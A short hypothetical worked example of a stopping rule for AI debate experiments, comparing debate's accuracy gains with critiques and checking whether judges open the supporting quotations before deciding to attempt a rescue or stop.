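Suppose debate raises accuracy by 1 point, with a range from −2.3 to 4.3, while critiques raise it by 5.2 points. The honest debater makes the decisive point in 88 per cent of debates, but judges open the supporting quotation in only 35 per cent of those. The fifth row applies, so the team may attempt a rescue. The team requires judges to open the quotation before they answer, and predicts a gain of at least 5 points.

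In the second experiment, judges open the quotation 97 per cent of the time, and the critiques again produce a clear gain. Debate raises accuracy by 1.2 points, with a range from −2.1 to 4.5. Both delivery checks have now passed, so the last row applies and the team must stop, even though it has one rescue left and a better model came out that week.
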